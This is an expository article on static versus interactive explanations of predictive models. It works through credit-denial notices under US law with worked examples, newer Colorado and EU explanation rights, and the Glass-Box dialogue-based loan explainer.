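# Static and interactive explanations of AI systems, and why one explanation does not fit every user

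## What static and interactive explanation protocols are

Banks and hospitals score people with predictive models, which learn from past records to estimate an outcome for a new case, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The most accurate models often combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow step by step. Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for making model outputs understandable to the people who build the models, work with them or are affected by the results. The field goes back to rule-based medical programs of the 1970s. It revived in the 2010s as neural networks spread and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation raised the question of a "right to explanation" for automated decisions.

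XAI researchers call the person who receives an explanation the explainee and each input to the model, such as income or age, a feature. An explanation protocol is the set of rules for giving an explanation, which cover what the system outputs, in what order, and what the explainee may ask.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) presents a checklist of properties that the maker of an explanation method should report, including whether its protocol is static or interactive. Under a static protocol, the designer fixes in advance what the system will output. In the paper's example, a system always outputs the most significant factors for and against a prediction, but the user wants to know about a feature that isn't among them. The user has no way to learn why it is missing. The model may have ignored it, or its effect may have fallen just short of the cut-off. Under an interactive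 protocol, such as a web interface or a dialogue system, the user can investigate the missing feature.

Static protocols have clear advantages. A bank that sends every refused applicant the same kind of notice can check the format once, and two applicants with identical records get identical text. Applicants also don't need to know what to ask.

### Interactive displays and interactive explanations

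Many tools that look interactive only have an interactive display. A user can hover over a chart to read exact values or click through a dashboard's tabs, but every number was computed beforehand. As Sokol and Flach (2020) write in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, "the system is interactive but the explanation is not." In an interactive explanation, the content itself changes in response to the user. For example, a loan applicant might ask for an explanation that leaves out age, and the system then computes a new one, as Sokol and Flach's loan explainer, Glass-Box, does.

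Other researchers define interactivity more broadly. *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz's review of 91 publications, repeats an earlier definition under which an explanation is interactive if the user can drill down or ask for a different type. A menu of explanation methods meets this definition, but Sokol and Flach think a choice of method is not enough, because the user still cannot steer any single explanation towards a particular question. Two experiments on "interactive explanations" may therefore have tested quite different things, so one has to look at what the participants could change. For example, a slider that reruns the model on values the user picks changes the content of the explanation, while a zoom button does not.

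An explanation delivered in a chat window can still be static. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026), a position paper without an experiment, describes a hypothetical student who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same worked solution from an AI tutor each time. The explanation is static because it does not change in response to the student's repeated mistakes.

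Sokol and Flach adopt Schneider and Handali's distinction between one-off and iterative personalisation. In one-off personalisation, the user states preferences before the system generates anything, for instance by choosing which features may appear. The system can collect these preferences on a form and deliver a single output, so it does not need an interactive interface. In iterative personalisation, the user reacts to each explanation and asks for the next, which suits people who only discover what they want to know after seeing the first answer.

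Users can also give input that changes the model instead of the explanation. Sokol and Flach describe an email sorter that shows which words counted for and against each category and lets users adjust the weights of words they disagree with. These adjustments change how the program sorts later emails, but they do not let users question the explanation they were shown.

### Types of explanation

Most of the systems that researchers have compared use a few types of explanation. An invented applicant, Dana, earns 30,000 a year, owes 12,000 and has held the same job for two years. A bank's model gives Dana a 10 per cent chance of approval, against an average of 60 per cent for all applicants.

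A **feature attribution** gives each feature a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Dana's might be minus 35 points for debt, minus 20 for income and plus 5 for time in the job, which together account for the 50-point gap. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for computing these scores. SHAP adds features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. It guarantees that the average prediction plus all the scores equals the prediction for this person. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Dana's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the scores.

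A **counterfactual explanation** states a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. For example, if Dana had owed 9,000 instead of 12,000, the model would have approved the loan. Methods usually search for the smallest such change. Often several changes would work, since a higher income might also have been enough, so someone has to choose which to show. Sokol and Flach warn against reading these explanations causally. A counterfactual describes how the model behaves when one input differs, but paying off a debt in real life may change other things too.

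**Individual conditional expectation** (ICE) curves hold the rest of Dana's record fixed, run one feature through a range of values and plot the prediction at each. A **partial dependence** curve is the average of those curves over everyone in the data. If $f$ is the model, $z$ the value of the chosen feature and $r_i$ the rest of person $i$'s record, the curve is

$$PD(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z, r_i).$$

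The average shown by a partial dependence curve can mislead. Suppose a longer repayment period raises the approval chance by 20 percentage points for half the applicants and lowers it by 20 for the other half. The curve is then flat, even though the repayment period affects every applicant. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves each concern a single case, so the ICO's *Annexe 3*, the UK data protection regulator's guidance on supplementary models, classes them as local.

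A **decision path**, which anyone can check by hand, is available when the model is a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the features. Dana's path might show that she was refused because she owes more than 10,000 and earns no more than 40,000.

The decision path is a built-in explanation, because it comes straight from the model that made the prediction. LIME and SHAP are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure probes the finished model from outside. This difference affects faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. Sokol and Flach point out in their 2020 paper that when two built-in explanations contradict each other, the fault lies in the model and its makers should fix it. When post-hoc explanations contradict each other, the fault may lie in the model or in the explainer, and the user cannot tell which. Interactivity does not solve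 this problem, because an unfaithful explainer's answers to further questions are also unreliable.

### What users ask

Whether a fixed output is enough depends on what people want to know. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treated an explanation as the answer to a question. They began with a list of questions that existing XAI methods could answer, then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what the users of their AI products asked. The resulting XAI Question Bank has nine main categories and one for everything else. Here are the categories, applied to Dana's loan.

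| Category | What Dana might ask | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | What does the model look at in general? | Overall feature weights, partial dependence |
| Why | Why this score for me? | Feature attribution, decision path |
| Why not | Why was the answer not yes? | Counterfactual |
| How to be that | What would get me a yes? | Counterfactual |
| How to still be this | What could change and still leave me with a no? | Rules or ranges that guarantee the outcome |
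| What if | What if I owed 11,000? | ICE curve, or a rerun of the model |
| Input | Whose records did the model learn from? | Documentation of the data |
| Output | What does the score mean? | Documentation of the system |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Error rates |

A designer can answer several of these questions on a fixed page. The IBM interviewees thought questions about data and output belonged to the early days of using a system. But in a "what if" question the user supplies the value, and no page could list every value in advance. One interviewee complained about LIME for this reason. It would report that a pair of trousers was not going to sell because it was boot cut, and she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

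The interviews, however, don't show strong user demand for what-if features. Of the 170 user questions that Liao and colleagues gathered, only three concerned hypothetical changes, and the interviewees did not rank that category high. They ranked questions about why the system had produced a particular output near the top. Liao and colleagues note that few commercial products offered what-if features at the time, and suggest that people may not ask for what they have never seen. That is plausible, but the study can't test it. The interviewees were also designers at a single company, not the users themselves.

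In the later paper *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues worked with a team building a model to predict events such as unplanned hospital stays. They asked nine doctors and research nurses what questions they would want such a system to answer. The nine produced 54 questions, with one person asking three and another asking twelve. The twelve ranged from the main risk factors for a patient, through what had worked for similar patients, to the make-up of the training data. One of them was whether a patient was at risk because of not taking a drug as prescribed. This question is about one feature the user already has in mind, so a list of top factors answers it only if that feature happens to be on the list.

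Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, used a less leading method. They watched 12 art historians think aloud while using an image search tool for about 25 minutes each, and never prompted them to ask for explanations. When the researchers matched the remarks against the question bank's 49 questions, they had to add 11 more. Several of these have little to do with how a model computes anything, such as what a button does, which museum a picture comes from, or who made the system. Some of the original questions were also hard to tell apart in practice. Designers drew up the question bank in advance, so a system that offers its questions as a menu can still lack the one a user wants to ask.

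### The argument for dialogue

The theoretical case comes mostly from Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. People usually ask why something happened instead of some alternative, which Miller calls the foil. They are content with one or two causes out of many. When they explain something, they fit what they say to what they believe the listener knows. In one experiment that Miller reviews, participants read a police report about a man, George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight. Some heard that their partner already knew about George, others that the partner knew the circumstances of the fight. When asked why George did it, they picked causes they thought the partner had not heard about.

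A designer who writes a static explanation has to guess which alternative outcome the listener has in mind and what the listener already knows. Miller illustrates interactive explanation with an imaginary program that labels pictures of arthropods. A user asks why the program labeled a picture spider instead of beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs. The user asks how it knows that, and it highlights the legs it counted. The user asks where the link between spiders and eight legs came from, and then why the animal couldn't be an octopus. Each follow-up question depends on the answer before it. Miller adds that the exchange need not be verbal, since a user can also ask a question by clicking on part of an image.

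Another experiment in Miller's survey suggests that a designer can weaken an explanation by including everything. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the description also contained irrelevant facts, people predicted higher grades for the lazy student and lower grades for the diligent one. The effect disappeared in a follow-up where participants were told that the facts were picked at random from the student's history. Readers apparently take a fact's presence as a sign that it matters, so adding minor features to a notice weakens the effect of the important ones.

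All this evidence concerns people talking to people, but part of it can apply equally well to static designs. Miller suggests a default foil for users who don't state one, such as a typical patient without the disease. For a refused loan, the obvious foil is approval, and a single printed counterfactual addresses it. Miller also warns that explaining every decision unasked becomes more distracting as users learn how a system behaves. A static explanation cannot give a second answer that depends on how the user responded to the first.

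Practitioners say they want to ask follow-up questions. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. All 26 looked at the top five to eight features for a prediction. Twenty-four disliked having no way to follow up, 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions, and 24 raised the idea of a dialogue before the interviewer did. Twenty-four also complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was, which a designer could address by printing an accuracy figure next to a static chart.

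These are stated preferences from people already comfortable with the tools. The participants did not use a dialogue system or take a test of understanding. Lakkaraju, Slack and their colleague Sameer Singh later helped build such a system, TalkToModel, which researchers could evaluate.

### Expert systems and the first explanation dialogues

Programs that users could question existed before any of the methods above. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program made of if-then rules taken from specialists) that advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. When MYCIN asked for a fact about a patient, the doctor could ask why it was needed, and MYCIN would show the rule that used it. The doctor could also ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion and see the rules behind it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating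 Explanations* that both experts and nonexperts would more readily accept a consulting program that could explain its actions. Almost all commercial expert-system tools copied MYCIN's approach to explanation.

These explanations were built in and interactive, but they could draw only on what the rules contained. A doctor could not find out why a rule was medically sound, or why the program had taken this line of questioning, because the program held no information on either point.

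Around 1990 a second group of researchers began studying explanation as a conversation. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which Miller describes, taught complex principles through dialogue. It kept a record of what the user seemed to know, updated it as the user asked for clarification, and planned the explanation piece by piece so that an interruption could start a side discussion. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris built a system that also recorded each utterance's intended effect on the listener. If the listener didn't understand, the system could work out which part had failed and try another way. They rejected fixed templates for explanatory text as too rigid to recover from a misunderstanding. Both systems were built for tutoring and advice, not to explain an AI's own decisions. Cawsey tested EDGE on only a few people and did not compare it with a fixed text.

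When XAI revived, most of the new methods went back to producing a single output. Sokol and Flach attribute this partly to designers who saw no benefit in interaction and partly to the effort involved. Besides the explanation method, a dialogue system needs an interface and software to interpret questions, word replies and manage the conversation, and most of these parts have to be rebuilt for each new dataset. Dialogues are also harder to test than static explanations because two users may never see the same explanation, so evaluators may need several rounds of user studies to find out whether the system works.

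## Credit denial notices and the feature that is not on the list

In the United States, a lender that denies a credit application must give its reasons. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements the act, covers the details. The resulting letter, called an adverse action notice, is a static explanation whose protocol comes largely from the law.

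The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The notice can either give the reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them. The reasons have to be specific, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score. Once the lender has given its reasons, Regulation B gives applicants no right to ask about anything left out.

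The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on these rules. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has to disclose every principal reason for a refusal. The bureau sets no fixed number but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders keep to four in practice, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). The reasons must be factors the lender's model actually scored, even if their link to repayment is obscure, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

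As republished on the website CustomsMobile in August 2026, Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of reasons for denying credit, such as "length of employment", "bankruptcy" and "no credit file". Lenders may write their own notices instead. A lender whose real reason isn't on the checklist is not allowed to tick the closest one.

A refused applicant may find two lists in the same letter, one explaining the credit score and the other explaining the refusal. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score has to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit checks. The lender still has to give its own reasons for the refusal.

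### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), also known as Circular 2022-03, concluded that lenders must give reasons for a refusal even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons, and that not understanding the model is no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explainers only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on one must be able to check the accuracy of its explanations, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms.

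Neither circular is current guidance, because the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and did not object to either circular specifically. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, lists the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) as withdrawn in its online library.

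The withdrawal did not change the act, Regulation B or the official commentary, the three sources on which the 2022 circular based its conclusions. A lender with an opaque model therefore has the same duty as before, but less reason to fear the bureau. The bureau also announced that it would not prioritise enforcement against lenders that depart from withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general can still bring cases under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the bureau.

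### A refusal with eight features

Suppose a lender scores an applicant called Ines. Its model is additive, meaning that each feature adds or subtracts points and the score is the sum. Someone who is average on every feature scores +2.20, and the lender approves anyone above 0. Card utilisation is the share of her credit card limits that Ines is using, and recent inquiries are checks that other lenders have made on her credit file.

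| Feature | Contribution | On the notice? | Score if this contribution were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | −0.90 | Yes | +0.60 |
| Missed payment | −0.70 | Yes | +0.40 |
| Short credit history | −0.50 | Yes | +0.20 |
| Recent inquiries | −0.40 | Yes | +0.10 |
| Time in job | −0.35 | No | +0.05 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.25 | No | −0.05 |
| Savings | 0 | No | −0.30 |
| Income | +0.60 | No | −0.90 |

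The contributions add up to −2.50, which gives Ines a score of −0.30, and the lender denies her credit. Its notice lists the four features that lowered her score the most.

Ines wonders whether changing jobs last year hurt her application. It did, because with an average time in her job and everything else the same, she would have scored +0.05 and got the loan. She also wonders about her savings, which had no effect. Neither feature is on the notice, so she can't tell that her time in the job mattered and her savings didn't.

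### What a reader can infer from a list of four

The list does carry some information about the features it omits. Let $a_j$ be the number of points that feature $j$ took off the score, counted as zero if it took off none. Let $a_{(4)}$ be the smallest loss among the four listed features. If the reader knows that the lender lists the four largest losses, then for every omitted feature

$$0 \le a_j \le a_{(4)}.$$

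Ines can infer only that no feature missing from the list hurt her application more than her recent inquiries did. Three questions remain open.

Ines can't tell from the notice whether an omitted feature had any effect, since the lower limit on its loss is zero. She also can't tell whether it was decisive. She is 0.30 short, so a feature was decisive by itself if it lowered her score by more than 0.30. If the last listed loss were 0.30 or less, she could rule out every omitted feature as decisive by itself. It is 0.40, so an omitted feature could have lowered her score by more or less than she needed. On a real notice she couldn't even run this test, because the lender doesn't have to print the points or the gap.

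The third unknown is the combined effect of several omitted features. Ines has four omitted features, and each could have lowered her score by up to 0.40, so together they could have lowered it by up to 1.60, more than five times the gap. They actually lowered it by 0.60. Two other invented applicants, Omar and Ruth, have the same four listed contributions and total score as Ines, so all three receive the same notice.

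| Omitted feature | Ines | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | −0.35 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Income | +0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What would have reversed the refusal | Average time in job | Nothing among these four | An average value on any two of the first three |

The list includes every feature that mattered for Omar, but it omits three that hurt Ruth. Raising only one of those three to the average would not have got her the loan, though raising any two would have.

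Printing the points for the listed features would not distinguish these applicants. In all three cases, the four listed contributions add up to −2.50, and 2.20 − 2.50 gives the final score of −0.30. Ines could check that sum and reasonably conclude that nothing else had counted, when in fact her income had cancelled out the effect of her time in the job and her debts. The Explanation Navigator study, a user experiment, examined how people fill such gaps in practice.

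"Decisive" here means that moving one feature to its average value would have reversed the refusal. A better-than-average value could also have helped. With an unusually low debt-to-income ratio, for example, that feature could have contributed positively, which alone might have got Ines the loan. Changing any one of five features would have been enough, so no single change was necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates necessary from sufficient reasons and classes nearly all existing counterfactual methods as producing sufficient ones. An applicant who receives one such explanation learns one way to get the loan, but not that there were others.

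The arithmetic is this simple only because the model is additive. When features interact, a feature's SHAP score does not equal the change in the prediction from changing that feature. To find out whether time in the job was decisive, the lender would have to change the value and run the model again.

### Two lawful lists for the same refusal

Which four features appear on Ines's notice also depends on how the lender chose them. The commentary suggests two methods and accepts any other that produces substantially similar results. A lender can list the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, as Ines's lender did, or below the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the applicants in this second group had the following averages, which give them a typical score of +0.10.

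| Feature | Ines | Average of applicants who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | −0.90 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| Missed payment | −0.70 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Short credit history | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Recent inquiries | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Time in job | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Savings | 0 | −0.05 | None |
| Income | +0.60 | −0.20 | None |

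Time in job now ties for first place, and recent inquiries drop off the list. People who barely pass also tend to have heavily used cards, so card utilisation distinguishes Ines from them less. Both notices are accurate and the commentary allows both methods, but only one notice answers her question. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use either method, and they want the law to require lenders to disclose how they choose their reasons.

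### The assumptions behind a short list of reasons

Barocas and colleagues group principal reasons with counterfactual explanations because both give the applicant a few features and withhold the rest. Principal reasons justify a decision by naming what counted most against the applicant, who may be unable to change any of it. But a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would lead to a different decision, and it may omit the biggest factor if something else is easier to change. In the worst case, an applicant who was refused mainly because of something she couldn't control is left believing that she could have controlled the outcome.

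The paper identifies four assumptions that both kinds of explanation share. The most important for an unlisted feature is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action that affects nothing else. Ines might respond to her notice by paying off part of her card debt, which cuts the loss on card utilisation from 0.90 to 0.50 and would raise her score to +0.10. But suppose she gets the money by moving to a better-paid job, and the loss on time in job rises from 0.35 to 0.50. If we leave out any gain from the higher income, she now scores −0.05, and the lender refuses her again. She did what the notice implied and had no warning that changing jobs would count against her.

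A further assumption is that a lender can compare unlike features using only its data. To decide which change is smallest, the lender needs a common scale for income and years in a job. Based on their data, one lender might treat a year of employment as equal to 5,000 dollars of income and another might treat it as equal to 10,000, so the two could recommend different changes to the same person. Neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for that person.

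These explanations also assume that the loan decision is separate from the rest of an applicant's life. An applicant who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job won't stay in the old one to improve a credit score.

Finally, these explanations assume that the model stays the same over time, that increasing a given feature always helps or always hurts, and that there are only two outcomes. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so a change that would have worked in March may fail in September. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), have argued that the law should treat such an explanation as a promise, which the lender must honour if the applicant makes the change. A model might also score people with two to four years in a job above those with five, and an applicant whose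 notice mentions only "length of employment" would not know whether theirs was too short or too long. Lenders also set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so a lender could choose to explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most.

That last possibility is part of a wider objection, that whoever selects the reasons gains power over the person who reads them. Barocas and colleagues show that the law leaves room for self-serving choices, but they don't present evidence that lenders make them. They call for research into what people do after receiving such explanations.

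### The case for the fixed list

In the 2022 circular, the bureau said the adverse action notice has two main purposes, consumer protection and education. It also quoted a court's reasoning that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. This effect does not depend on applicants asking anything, because lenders need a reason ready for everyone they refuse.

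A fixed format also makes those reasons easy to check. The notice is determined by the applicant's data, the model and the selection method, so an auditor with stored copies of all three can regenerate it and see whether the reasons match. The auditor can also compare thousands of notices to find applicants who had the same record but were given different reasons. If the lender explained denials through a dialogue, it would have to keep every conversation to allow the same checks.

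Short lists also help people spot factual errors. If Ines never missed a payment, the second item on her notice shows her that the lender has bad data, and she can dispute it without understanding the model. The notice costs little to produce and can be sent by post.

Four feature names without numbers also reveal little about the model. Barocas and colleagues review ways to make explanations more useful, such as offering a range of counterfactuals or letting people explore changes for themselves. Credit Karma, a consumer finance company, already had a credit score simulator when they wrote. But each additional answer reveals more of the model, and Sokol and Flach's Glass-Box has the same problem because it accepts repeated queries. Lenders that fear having their models copied or gamed are therefore unlikely to let applicants explore freely. This secrecy also protects lenders that choose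 their reasons badly, so an auditor's access to the model matters more here than the applicant's.

All these advantages survive if the notice contains more than four features, which suggests an obvious repair.

### Listing every reason

Some lenders may already disclose all their reasons for a refusal. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B*, a consultancy's guide for lenders, generally advises clients to do so. A complete list for Ines would name six features. She would learn that her time in the job had counted against her and that her savings had not.

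She still wouldn't know that time in job was decisive and her debt-to-income ratio was not, because the list would only name them both. The longer list might also weaken the message about her cards. Irrelevant facts diluted the important ones in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, though minor reasons for a refusal are not irrelevant.

Including the points and the gap of 0.30 in the notice would fix the first problem. Ines could then see that 0.35 would close the gap and 0.25 would not, and she could add up any combination. With eight features in an additive model, this fits on a page. It still wouldn't tell her how many more months in the job would be enough. For that she would need the points for every possible value of every feature, which is the whole model.

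The approach stops working for complex models. Barocas and colleagues note that a learned model can use so many features that advice on each would overwhelm the reader. If the features interact, the lender can't just add up the points either, and would have to run the model again for each combination. Eight features have 255 possible combinations, and 30 have more than a billion, even before counting different values for each feature. A fixed page can't hold that many answers, but an interactive system can compute just the ones somebody asks for.

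A smaller change would have solved Ines's problem. The lender could mark every feature that, if changed by itself, would have reversed the refusal, and name the ones that had no effect. For Ines, that means five marked features and a note about savings. The lender could run the test automatically, even on a complex model, and an auditor could repeat it. Ruth would gain less, because none of her omitted features was decisive alone.

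### Rights to a further answer in Colorado and Europe

A new Colorado law keeps the fixed notice and adds a right to ask for more. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state has since adopted detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

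Under *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), a company whose automated system materially influenced an adverse decision has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. It must also offer a simple way to request more information, including the types, categories and sources of personal data used. Consumers can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. A lender can meet the notice requirements by extending its federal notice. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a broader duty than the statute does, to show customers "all data used". Under the statute, Ines could find out that the lender had used employment data and where it came from, but she would not necessarily learn that this data led to the denial.

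European law gives her a stronger claim. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if another company draws strongly on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). People affected by such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court settled what that phrase requires.

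The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after, so that she could check the result.

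The Court of Justice took a different view, holding that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied, in a form that let her understand which of her personal data it had used and contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. They also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Colorado's law, by contrast, lets a company withhold trade secrets as long as it notifies the consumer.

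The ruling would partly help Ines. She could find out that the lender had used her time in the job, even if it wasn't among the four largest losses, and the lender might also have to explain what difference a longer time would have made. But the court didn't specify whether a company has to cover every input or can choose one or two variations. It also didn't require a dialogue, so a single written reply could satisfy the judgment, and the demand for concision favours that format.

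Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation to people adversely affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply.

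The starting date of Article 86 is open to argument. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 kept the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes. Article 86 is not among the obligations on makers and users of high-risk systems that the amendments postponed, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the new date for stand-alone ones, including those that control access to essential services, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Refused borrowers can count on Article 86 only from then. Even then, it requires an explanation of only the "main elements" of a decision, so a lender could reasonably leave out the fifth-largest factor.

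## Glass-Box, a loan explainer that accepts the user's conditions

Her lender's notice didn't tell Ines whether her short time in the job had hurt her application, or whether her savings had. Glass-Box, a prototype that Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach built at the University of Bristol, lets users ask questions like these. A user can name a feature that the explanation must use or leave out, and the program searches for a counterfactual that meets the condition. Sokol and Flach (2018) described it as the first device they knew of that explained a model's predictions through a spoken dialogue.

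### From a spoken question to a reply

Glass-Box explains a decision tree trained on the German Credit data, a public set of loan applicants' records labelled as good or bad credit risks. Sokol and Flach chose a tree because they could read explanations directly from its structure, which guaranteed that the explanations were correct. The user plays one of ten invented applicants by scanning a QR code on a printed card. The user can then edit the applicant's record, for instance by telling the device that the applicant is 27, not 45.

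The hardware is a do-it-yourself voice kit from Google. A cloud service transcribes the user's speech, or the user types into a chat window. A language module identifies the type of question and the features it mentions. A simple logic unit then turns the question into constraints on which features the counterfactual must and must not use. A search through the tree finds the shortest counterfactual within those constraints, and the interface puts it into a sentence. Sokol and Flach assembled the language module for this one task, whereas later systems such as TalkToModel use a language model.

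In the published example, the model declines a loan application and the applicant asks why. Glass-Box replies that an income above £1,000, instead of £750, would have secured the loan. The applicant then asks what else would work, leaving aside income and type of employment. Glass-Box replies that the applicant already has two loans and would have got this one after paying them back. The program only had to drop those two features from its search to produce the second answer.

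### Finding the nearest approval in a small tree

Suppose Ines applies to another lender, whose model is a decision tree with four tests. The first is card utilisation. Applicants who use at most 50 per cent of their card limits face one more test, on recent inquiries. Everyone else is tested on time in the job, and those with less than 24 months face a final test on age. Each row below is a leaf, or end point of the tree, and a dash marks a test that is not on the path to that leaf.

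| Leaf | Card utilisation above 50%? | More than two inquiries? | At least 24 months in job? | Aged 25 or over? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | – | – | Approve |
| B | No | Yes | – | – | Refuse |
| C | Yes | – | Yes | – | Approve |
| D | Yes | – | No | Yes | Approve |
| E | Yes | – | No | No | Refuse |

Ines uses 80 per cent of her limits, has four recent inquiries, has been in her job for 10 months and is 24. She lands in leaf E, and the lender refuses her.

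Glass-Box looks for counterfactuals by comparing her leaf with every leaf that has the other outcome. Let $T(l)$ be the set of tests on the path to leaf $l$, and let $s_k(l)$ be 1 if that path answers yes to test $k$ and 0 if it answers no. The distance between two leaves is the number of shared tests that they answer differently:

$$d(l, l') = \sum_{k \in T(l) \cap T(l')} |s_k(l) - s_k(l')|.$$

Tests that appear on only one of the two paths count as zero. Leaf D differs from E only on age, and leaf C differs from E only on time in the job, so both are at distance 1. Checking only D, the leaf next to Ines's own, would not be enough, because leaves on other branches can be just as close.

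Leaf A also has a distance of 1, since card utilisation is the only test it shares with E. But Ines could not reach A by paying down her cards alone. With four inquiries she would land in leaf B, and the lender would refuse her again, so reaching A would take two changes. The distance only compares leaves, so a correct answer for Ines also depends on checking her record against the tests her path skipped.

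### Questions with conditions attached

The 2020 article describes three kinds of "why" question. A plain "why?" returns the shortest counterfactual, "why despite" asks for one that excludes a feature, and "why given" asks for one that includes it. Users can combine these conditions, ask "what if" about a record they create, or ask whether the decision is fair.

| What Ines asks | Constraint on the search | Result on this tree |
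|---|---|---|
| Why? | None | Approval at age 25, or with 24 months in the job |
| Why, despite my age? | Must not use age | Approval with 24 months in the job |
| Why, given my card use? | Must use card utilisation | Approval with at most 50% utilisation and at most two inquiries |
| What if I had only two inquiries? | None, since Ines supplies the new record | Still a refusal |
| Is the decision fair? | Must use a protected feature | A warning, because a different age would have reversed the refusal |

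When Ines asks a plain "why?", two counterfactuals tie for shortest. Sokol and Flach regard choosing between equally short counterfactuals as an open problem. They suggest setting a penalty for changing each feature, preferring leaves that hold more training examples, or using the user's preferences. Each time Ines repeats the question, Glass-Box gives the next shortest counterfactual, and it tells her when no more fit her conditions.

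With a "why given" request, Ines can get an answer that the denial notice could not give her. If she requires the explanation to use her time in the job, she learns that 24 months instead of 10 would have been enough. The 2018 paper does not list "why given" among the requests that the device accepted. In that paper, a "partially-fixed" explanation excludes a feature, while the 2020 article uses almost the same name for one that requires a feature.

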